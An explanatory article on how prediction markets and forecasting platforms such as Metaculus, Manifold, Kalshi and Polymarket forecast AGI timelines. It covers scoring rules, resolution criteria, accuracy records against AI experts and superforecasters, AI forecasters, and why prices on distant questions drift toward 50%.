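# Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on AI timelines and AI risk

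## How do forecasting platforms put a date on AGI, and why might they beat experts?

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probability forecasts from many people and combine them into a single figure. Most of their questions concern elections, wars, interest rates and sport. A few concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The resulting dates are widely quoted. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus counts its AGI question among its most cited.

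Forecasting platforms build on an older idea. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than any central planner can. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement supporting prediction markets, where people trade on future events, as an aid to public and private decisions. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus recounts this history in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Supporters of the platforms now extend the idea to AGI, arguing that a crowd of forecasters can predict its arrival better than AI experts can.

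### Real money, play money and no money

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets for real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, supervises Kalshi as an exchange. The business is young. The United States had an average of about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict and Those Who Do*.

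A prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to get back 40 cents for every 30 she spends, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract at 70 cents, which pushes the price down. The price at which buying and selling balance can be read as the market's probability, here about 30%.

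In practice, buyers and sellers face different prices. In November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a "Yes" on the range from $1.5 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a "No" cost 37.3 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.056 for a certain $1. Buying "No" at 37.3 cents amounts to selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents, and Polymarket rounded the midpoint of the two "Yes" prices, 65.5 cents, to 66%. The gap tends to be wider when trades are rare, which makes the midpoint less informative.

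Manifold works in much the same way with play money, and its users write their own questions. On Metaculus, users state probabilities directly and stake nothing, so it is not a prediction market. They receive a score once the platform publishes the resolution, the official answer to the question.

### How a score rewards an honest forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over N questions:

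Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, which average to a score of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability q, and let her report p. Her expected score is

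q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't control the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 80% and reports 80%, she expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 90% to look bold raises her expected score to 0.17, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.20.

Many plausible scoring rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

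Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the square for its own rankings. This rule also rewards honesty, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus also averages scores over time, so a stale forecast counts for every day it stands.

### From many forecasts to one date

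Metaculus' combined forecast, called the community prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In Metaculus' example, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. If the middle user withdraws, it falls to 50%. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over possible dates. The platform combines these curves, and the headline date is the point with half the probability on either side.

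Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. It orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If 1,900 forecasts were standing on a question, the newest 90 or so would carry about two-thirds of the weight. The date can therefore respond quickly to news, but it can also move because different people are forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) raises this possibility about aggregate forecasts in general.

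Markets also let traders bet more when they are more confident, whereas Metaculus gives each user one vote in the median. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that a stranger bluffing about a topic therefore counts as much as an expert on it. The reply there is that one vote per user also prevents cranks from gaining influence by staking more.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

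Two Metaculus questions supply most of the AGI dates in circulation, and their resolution criteria, the written rules for settling them, are quite specific.

The easier milestone is "weakly general AI". The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single system:

- It must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a program that judges mistake for a human in typed conversation.
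- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test.
- It must learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that long defeated learning programs because its rewards are so rare.

The harder milestone, plain "general AI", also has four tests. The full text appears on a copy of the question at another platform, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*:

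- The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges set out to unmask it.
- With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, it must average at least 90% and score no lower than 75% in any subject.
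- On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve at least 90% of the interview-level ones with its first answer.

The system must also be "unified" rather than a bundle of specialised programs. For instance, the same system must be able to report on its progress while it builds the car.

The general AI question resolves through whichever of these comes first: a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. It resolves to the day someone first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes later.

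### The current dates

On 6 December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. On 26 October, the median had been 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. For weakly general AI, the median on 26 October was 3 September 2027, and the middle half ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Since that range began a month before, the crowd, read literally, gave a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. Some of this may come from old forecasts that nobody had revised.

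Other platforms use different milestones. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* bet on the year an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists the contract under January 2024. The prices below come from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. The expert dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions).

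| Who | Milestone | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | General AI | Median April 2030 | 6 December 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 | 26 October 2026 |
| Manifold | General AI, Metaculus' criteria | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |
| Manifold | Demanding Turing test | Mean 2046 | May 2026 |
| Kalshi, via Solflare | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 |
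| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |

Manifold and Metaculus differ partly because Manifold's headline year is a mean, and a small probability of a very late date can make the mean years later. One trader on *AGI When?* noticed this when the headline year was 2031 but 62% of the probability was on 2025 to 2029, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The copy of the Metaculus question is also a very small market, with a trading volume of about 12,000 units of play money, compared with 1.1 million on *AGI When?*.

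The gap of about twenty years between Metaculus and the experts exists mostly because they are forecasting different milestones. The institute's milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone is reached when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists. It doesn't require a robot that can build a car, but it requires far more than passing a few set tests.

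The survey dates are also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' probability for 2050 would be closer to 40% than 50%, and their median date would be later.

A better comparison is within the panel, where experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks and their medians were three years apart. So the twenty-year gap probably comes more from the choice of milestone, and perhaps the sort of person who volunteers for AGI questions on Metaculus, than from any general split between forecasters and specialists.

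### The argument for the platforms

The case for forecasting platforms over experts rests on their rules, which penalize wrong forecasts, and doesn't require the average Metaculus user to know more about machine learning than a researcher. A pundit who gives a newspaper a date for AGI loses nothing by being wrong and may gain attention by being extreme. A trader who is wrong loses money, and a Metaculus user publicly loses rank and prize money. Researchers can also take part, and can profit by correcting a price they know is wrong. In principle, a market price therefore reflects what the experts know as well as what everyone else knows.

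This is Hayek's argument applied to forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson took it furthest in 2000, when he proposed "futarchy", a system in which markets would judge whether policies deliver what politicians promise. The heads of the two large exchanges are more emphatic. Shane Coplan of Polymarket has called his site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", and Tarek Mansour of Kalshi advertises "quintessential truth machines".

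Pooling also has a mathematical basis. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. If the event happens in the earlier example, where three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, their squared errors average 0.28. Their mean forecast of 53% has a squared error of 0.22, and the difference of 0.06 is the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast therefore never does worse than the individuals do on average, and it gains most where people disagree. Metaculus' median works on the same principle but lacks this guarantee. In this example, its squared error is 0.16.

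Platforms also update their forecasts continually, whereas a survey's results are fixed the day it closes. In June 2025, according to Asterisk, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the strikes went ahead. Because the platforms keep every past forecast, anyone can check their calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Few experts leave a record that would allow this.

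Anonymous forecasters also usually lack two conflicts of interest that experts can have. Staff at AI companies often own shares whose value rises with expectations of AGI, and academic sceptics have published positions to defend. However, the forecasting crowd is not a neutral sample. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and one of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

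The best precedent is the work of the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which, as Metaculus summarises it, showed that pooled forecasts outperformed professional intelligence analysts on geopolitical questions, even though the analysts had access to classified information. AI researchers may likewise fail to outperform pooled forecasts, despite their early access to new models.

### The argument for the experts

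Success at forecasting geopolitics may be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast AGI. A good generalist can estimate the chance of a coup from the many coups on record, but AGI has no such record, so a forecast has to rest on some understanding of what present systems can do, why they fail and how quickly the failures are disappearing. AI experts have that understanding, and those inside the leading companies also see results months before the public does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters over the preceding 18 months.

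Market prices could in theory reflect this private knowledge, but The Information reported that companies were scrambling to prevent staff from betting on confidential information. The crowd mostly sees what experts choose to publish. Metaculus lists the November 2026 timelines update from the AI Futures Project, a group of specialist forecasters, among the factors behind its general AI forecast, so the crowd's date is partly based on expert opinion.

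Averaging forecasts also helps less when forecasters have read the same things. It removes the errors that differ from person to person but not the errors everyone shares, a condition that Metaculus itself attaches to the wisdom of crowds. Nineteen hundred people who have read the same few essays may hold far fewer than nineteen hundred independent opinions.

Financial reward is central to the case for markets, but it is small for questions about AI, so a researcher with real insight into 2030 has little to win. Kalshi traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). The few dozen AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket had a total volume of $25 million up to March 2026, according to Asterisk, and were about which company would have the top model on a given date.

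## Have the platforms been more accurate than experts on AI?

The claim that forecasting platforms beat experts on AI conflates three comparisons: platforms with guesswork, superforecasters with AI experts, and platforms with AI experts. Only the last tests the claim directly, and it has the least evidence, with one test on two questions and one market with a few scattered prices. Two studies from 2023 compare Metaculus with guesswork. Superforecasters and AI experts have been compared on more questions, but those results may not hold for a platform's crowd, because organisers select superforecasters for their accuracy, whereas anyone can join Metaculus or Manifold.

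### Platforms against guesswork

In March 2023 a critic calculated that Metaculus' community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, which is "near chance", since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small part of the record, and published a study of all 152 resolved questions in its AI categories. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207. A second Metaculus forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

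The other 88 questions asked for a number or a date. For every possible cut-off, Metaculus calculated a Brier score for the forecast probability that the answer would fall below it, then averaged those scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range.

Whether 0.207 is near chance depends on how hard the questions were. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p, which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated events happening exactly as often as the community prediction implied, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the data are consistent with good calibration.

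Forecasters can be well calibrated, however, without knowing anything about the individual questions. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who answered 30% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. The results on numerical questions are better evidence that the crowd knew something, although the baseline there, an even spread over a wide range, is also easy to beat.

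A tournament with prize money produced weaker results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) evaluated the forecasts with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave the true value, relative to an even spread. An even spread scores zero, and higher is better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% did no better than an even spread. Accuracy did not depend on the number of forecasters, and Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

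Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standardised tests researchers use to compare AI models, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Overall, these errors cancelled out. Prieto doubts that every question was a good measure of AI progress. For instance, some used a supercomputer ranking that mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations.

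An earlier Metaculus series, which included top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. The questions were different, so this is only weak evidence that choosing forecasters who know the field helps.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

The most careful comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. They answered 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores in the next few years to human extinction. They earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

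The first 38 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
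| MMLU (the exam in Metaculus' general AI criteria) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes, though they too considered them unlikely.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. If so, AI experts did better partly because AI happened to move fast.

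In the XPT, the median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not outperform a formula that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such formulas.

Todd's October 2026 review covers more recent forecasts and ranks the groups in the same order. It places the public close to the superforecasters and below the AI experts, who also predicted slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

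Many of the forecasts in the review come from LEAP, a continuing panel with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025. Three examples show the size of the errors:

- On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
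- The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, but AI got there in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd had publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a position to defend. The review also gives examples rather than an overall accuracy score for each group. It does include forecasts that held up, such as the common view that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

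"AI experts" can also mean very different people. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. Todd says AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

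People with fewer credentials who follow the latest models more closely have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most LEAP panellists, who answered later, expected a score below 40.7% at the end of 2026.

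The survey respondents had mixed results on other questions. They predicted a score of 88% on a programming benchmark, where the actual score was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark, where it was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

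### Platforms against AI experts

The closest thing to a direct test is very small. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' predictions of the best MATH and MMLU scores by 30 June 2023. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had commissioned benchmark forecasts from the platform Hypermind in 2021. A year later, the actual scores were far higher than the forecasters had considered likely. Steinhardt and other experts had also expected slower progress.

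In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year and later compared them with those of Metaculus, Hypermind, and the XPT's experts and superforecasters. Metaculus and Steinhardt did best, and both were well calibrated. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress most.

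This is the best evidence for the advocates' claim. An open crowd did about as well as a specialist who had just learned from a badly wrong forecast, and outperformed the XPT's experts. But the same few models determined both scores over the same year, so the two questions are little more than one observation. Hypermind, also a forecasting platform, came last, so the result is better evidence for Metaculus' crowd than for platforms in general.

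The Mathematical Olympiad offers another possible comparison, because Manifold had a market open during the XPT on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. The market grew out of a public disagreement in February 2022 between two AI risk researchers, Paul Christiano, who put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it above 16%. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post that set out the disagreement, a trader describes pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, apparently soon after the market opened. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, the price was 82%.

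AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so each probability can be scored against an outcome of 1:

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | Under 8% | Above 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | Over 16% | Below 0.71 |
| Manifold | Apparently soon after opening | 58%, then 40% | 0.18, then 0.36 |
| XPT experts | By October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
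| XPT superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Manifold | Before the July 2025 Olympiad | 82% | 0.03 |

A fair comparison requires Manifold's price in October 2022, when the XPT forecasts closed, but the prices above are from other dates. Any price above 8.6% that month would have beaten the experts, and a price that high seems likely given the early trading. However, one trader can move the market by 18 percentage points, so its price hardly reflects the judgment of a crowd. Also, when forecasts are scored on a single event that happened, the highest probability always gets the best score, whether or not the reasoning behind it was good.

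Polymarket had its own Olympiad contract, but its price is no substitute for a forecast of AI's performance. According to Struct's record of the trading, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, the contract relied on two named competitions to confirm a win. "Yes" traded at a tenth of a cent near the end, although AI had already performed at gold-medal level.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi do not appear to have published accuracy figures for their AI questions for 2025 and 2026, and no outside researcher appears to have calculated them, so the large exchanges' claims to accuracy have no visible support on AI. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. The article's closest comparison between a market and an expert is on climate.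 Polymarket's price implied a 34% chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated 28%. Comparing the platforms with experts on AI would require many such pairs of forecasts, with dates and outcomes.

### AI forecasters and the Millennium problems

Some of the strongest forecasters are now AI systems. An AI forecaster is typically a language model with added software that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence and combines several estimates into one probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes one that estimated, in five minutes and for $8, the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, within the 5–10% range given by a human superforecaster.

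In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark's questions come partly from data series, such as share prices, and partly from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using a baseline from 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

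Live contests avoid the problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 an AI led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions.

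The same article describes AI as an anomaly, a subject on which the best human and AI forecasters have been too slow every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 5% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.90.

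### Why forecasters underestimate AI

One explanation is that the forecasters were answering a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how this can happen. LEAP had asked whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland answered 2% because the question depended on recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. For 2030, where the delay matters less, Mayland said 40%, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were 20.4% and 20.5%. The two-year wait can't easily explain the 5% from summer 2026, though. If that question had required it, the right answer would have been close to zero.

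Lack of knowledge is another possible explanation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill at forecasting in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. Mayland suspects that some panellists had never seen a statement from the head of Google DeepMind in early 2025 that a Millennium problem might be solved within a year and a half. But a post that Kelsey Piper helped to draft found that machine learning researchers, like superforecasters, had failed to foresee the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. AI forecasters also gave a low estimate, even though they can read hundreds of sources in minutes.

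That suggests the problem lies in the forecasters' methods. Superforecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before. Mayland noted that the Millennium problems had been around for roughly a century on average, and that mathematicians had solved one of them. That record is weak evidence of what a new kind of solver can do. Extending a trend works better, but only if the forecaster picks the right trend. Todd's early forecasts fell about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, but many people instinctively expect 12%.

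Alexander reports that some experts do not think forecasters have a special weakness in forecasting AI. There is a reasonable statistical case for this view, because benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries all depend on how quickly AI improves, so a single wrong judgement about the pace can produce a dozen misses. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 20% chance might have been reasonable and would still do badly on all twelve questions. But this defence weakens as the misses repeat. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021, in the XPT and again on the LEAP panel, and each miss gave them a reason to revise.

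The bias also seems to be mostly in forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue. The 421 survey respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took exponential trends seriously have a good record on AI's technical progress but a worse one on politics, economics and culture. Nardo expects these three areas to matter increasingly to how AI develops.

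## Can questions about distant AGI or human extinction be settled?

The accuracy record covers questions that resolved within a few years, mostly using published numbers. A forecast of AGI or human extinction deserves the same trust only if someone can settle the question soon enough for forecasters to care about the reward. This is difficult for AGI and may be impossible for extinction.

### The last test sets the date

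Each of Metaculus' AGI questions requires one system to pass four tests, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each test by 2028. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If a single underlying ability determines all four results, the chance is 80%. Two forecasters who agree about each test can therefore give AGI probabilities that differ by about a factor of two.

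When a question requires an AI to pass several tests, one unusual test can also delay its resolution. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest part of the "weakly general AI" question because it is the only adversarial part. The Turing test also takes the most organising. A company can run an Atari game or a school exam by itself, but a Turing test needs human judges and a format that counts as equivalent to the Loebner Prize's silver medal.

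Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median forecast was July 2031. When the question closed in March 2025, Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question requires an equivalent test rather than the medal itself, so it can still be resolved, but someone will have to decide what counts as equivalent.

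The harder "general AI" question has a similar weakness because its test includes assembling a model car. An AI could do most of the world's office work and still fail the test until someone gave it a robot and a kit. The question can also be resolved by a statement from the developers or a panel vote. These alternatives make a deadlock less likely, but forecasters then have to predict the judgement of a company or a small panel as well as the progress of AI.

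Precise criteria for settling a question go out of date, but looser criteria would not help. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge.

Even short-term questions sometimes can't be settled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. For the same paper, a forecaster checked 100 computer-generated questions that ran for less than three months. Three had no valid answer because the data were unavailable, in one case due to a US government shutdown. The weakly general AI question can stay open until 2200, so its tests and sources have much longer to disappear.

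### Why the Metaculus date moved by three years

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The crowd's median date for general AI moved more than three years earlier in just over 13 months, but the change in probability was smaller than that suggests. In October 2025, the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. If the probability between October 2028 and the median was evenly spread, the crowd gave AGI about a 33% chance of arriving by mid-April 2030. In December 2026, it gave a 50% chance of arrival by that date.

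Going from 33% to 50% requires evidence that is about twice as likely if AGI arrives by April 2030 as if it arrives later. A year in which AI beat most forecasts of its abilities could plausibly provide that evidence. The shift of nearly seven months between late October and early December 2026 requires even less evidence. By the same method, it amounts to a rise from about 45% to 50%, and the AI Futures Project's new timelines and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both came out during that period.

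News could therefore account for the whole move, but that doesn't prove it did. The number of forecasters grew from about 1,800 to 1,900 between the two Octobers, and the newest forecasts carry most of the weight. A hundred newcomers who expected AGI early could have shifted the median a long way without anyone else changing their mind. Telling the two explanations apart would require following the same forecasters over time.

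Metaculus' list of "key factors" is little help. In October 2025, the list on Anthony's weakly general AI question showed 27 votes for a Chinese war with Taiwan, 22 for an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, and one for reliable AI agents.

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved by six weeks in the year to October 2026, while the date for general AI moved by more than two and a half years. Perhaps forecasters thought the easier milestone depended more on someone running the Turing test than on better AI.

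### What a ten-year wait does to a price

Prediction markets have an extra problem with distant questions, because a trader's money stays in the contract until it pays out or she sells. At 4% interest, $1 grows to $1.48 in ten years, so a promise of $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) showed how this creates a range of prices at which nobody wants to trade.

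Suppose every trader believes that an event has a 2% chance of happening and that the contract will pay out in ten years, when a dollar is worth 68 cents in today's money. A "Yes" is worth 2% of 68 cents, or 1.4 cents, so nobody will pay more than that for it. A "No" is worth 98% of 68 cents, or 66 cents, so nobody will bet against the event unless "Yes" costs at least 34 cents. Between 1.4 and 34 cents, no trader gains by correcting the price, so "Yes" could stay at 30 cents even though everyone believes the chance is 2%.

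In general, a trader with belief q leaves a price p alone when

1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

where b is what $1 would have grown to by the time the contract pays. In April 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. With 4% interest forgone until then, anyone who put the chance between 35% and 51% would have had no reason to trade.

The distortion tends to push prices towards 50%, because correcting an overpriced long shot takes a lot of money. If a "Yes" priced at 20 cents is really worth 22, the buyer makes 10%. If it is worth 18, a trader has to put up 80 cents for a "No" to gain two cents, a return of 2.5%.

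The data fit this account. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets and found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near closing but too close to 50% earlier. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found the same pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi prices were close to calibrated on average in the last hour. More than a month before closing, the average bias was large enough that a contract priced at 10 cents had roughly a 5% chance of paying out. Le groups together all trades made more than a month before closing, so we can learn little from the study about markets that are ten years from closing.

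Some of this bias can be corrected. On Polymarket, a bet that Jesus Christ would not return in 2025 cost around 96 cents for months. A 4% return is reasonable for locking up money for most of a year, so the price didn't necessarily mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) used such near-certain contracts to estimate how much traders discount for delay. Adjusting for this discount removed 48–88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to trade at lower prices when the wait for payment was longer. Correcting the price of a ten-year AGI contract this way would require near-certain contracts that also run for ten years.

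### Resale, interest and the two-year record

Traders can exit before the question resolves. Someone who bets against an overpriced event can sell that position as soon as the price falls, and Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves this out. Resale works well when traders expect news soon, as they often do with AI. Without news, it requires another trader with a reason to correct the price, and that trader faces the same wait. In the 2% example, prices from 1.9 to 5.8 cents are still stable with a year to go, so the price has to come down eventually, but most of the correction can come late.

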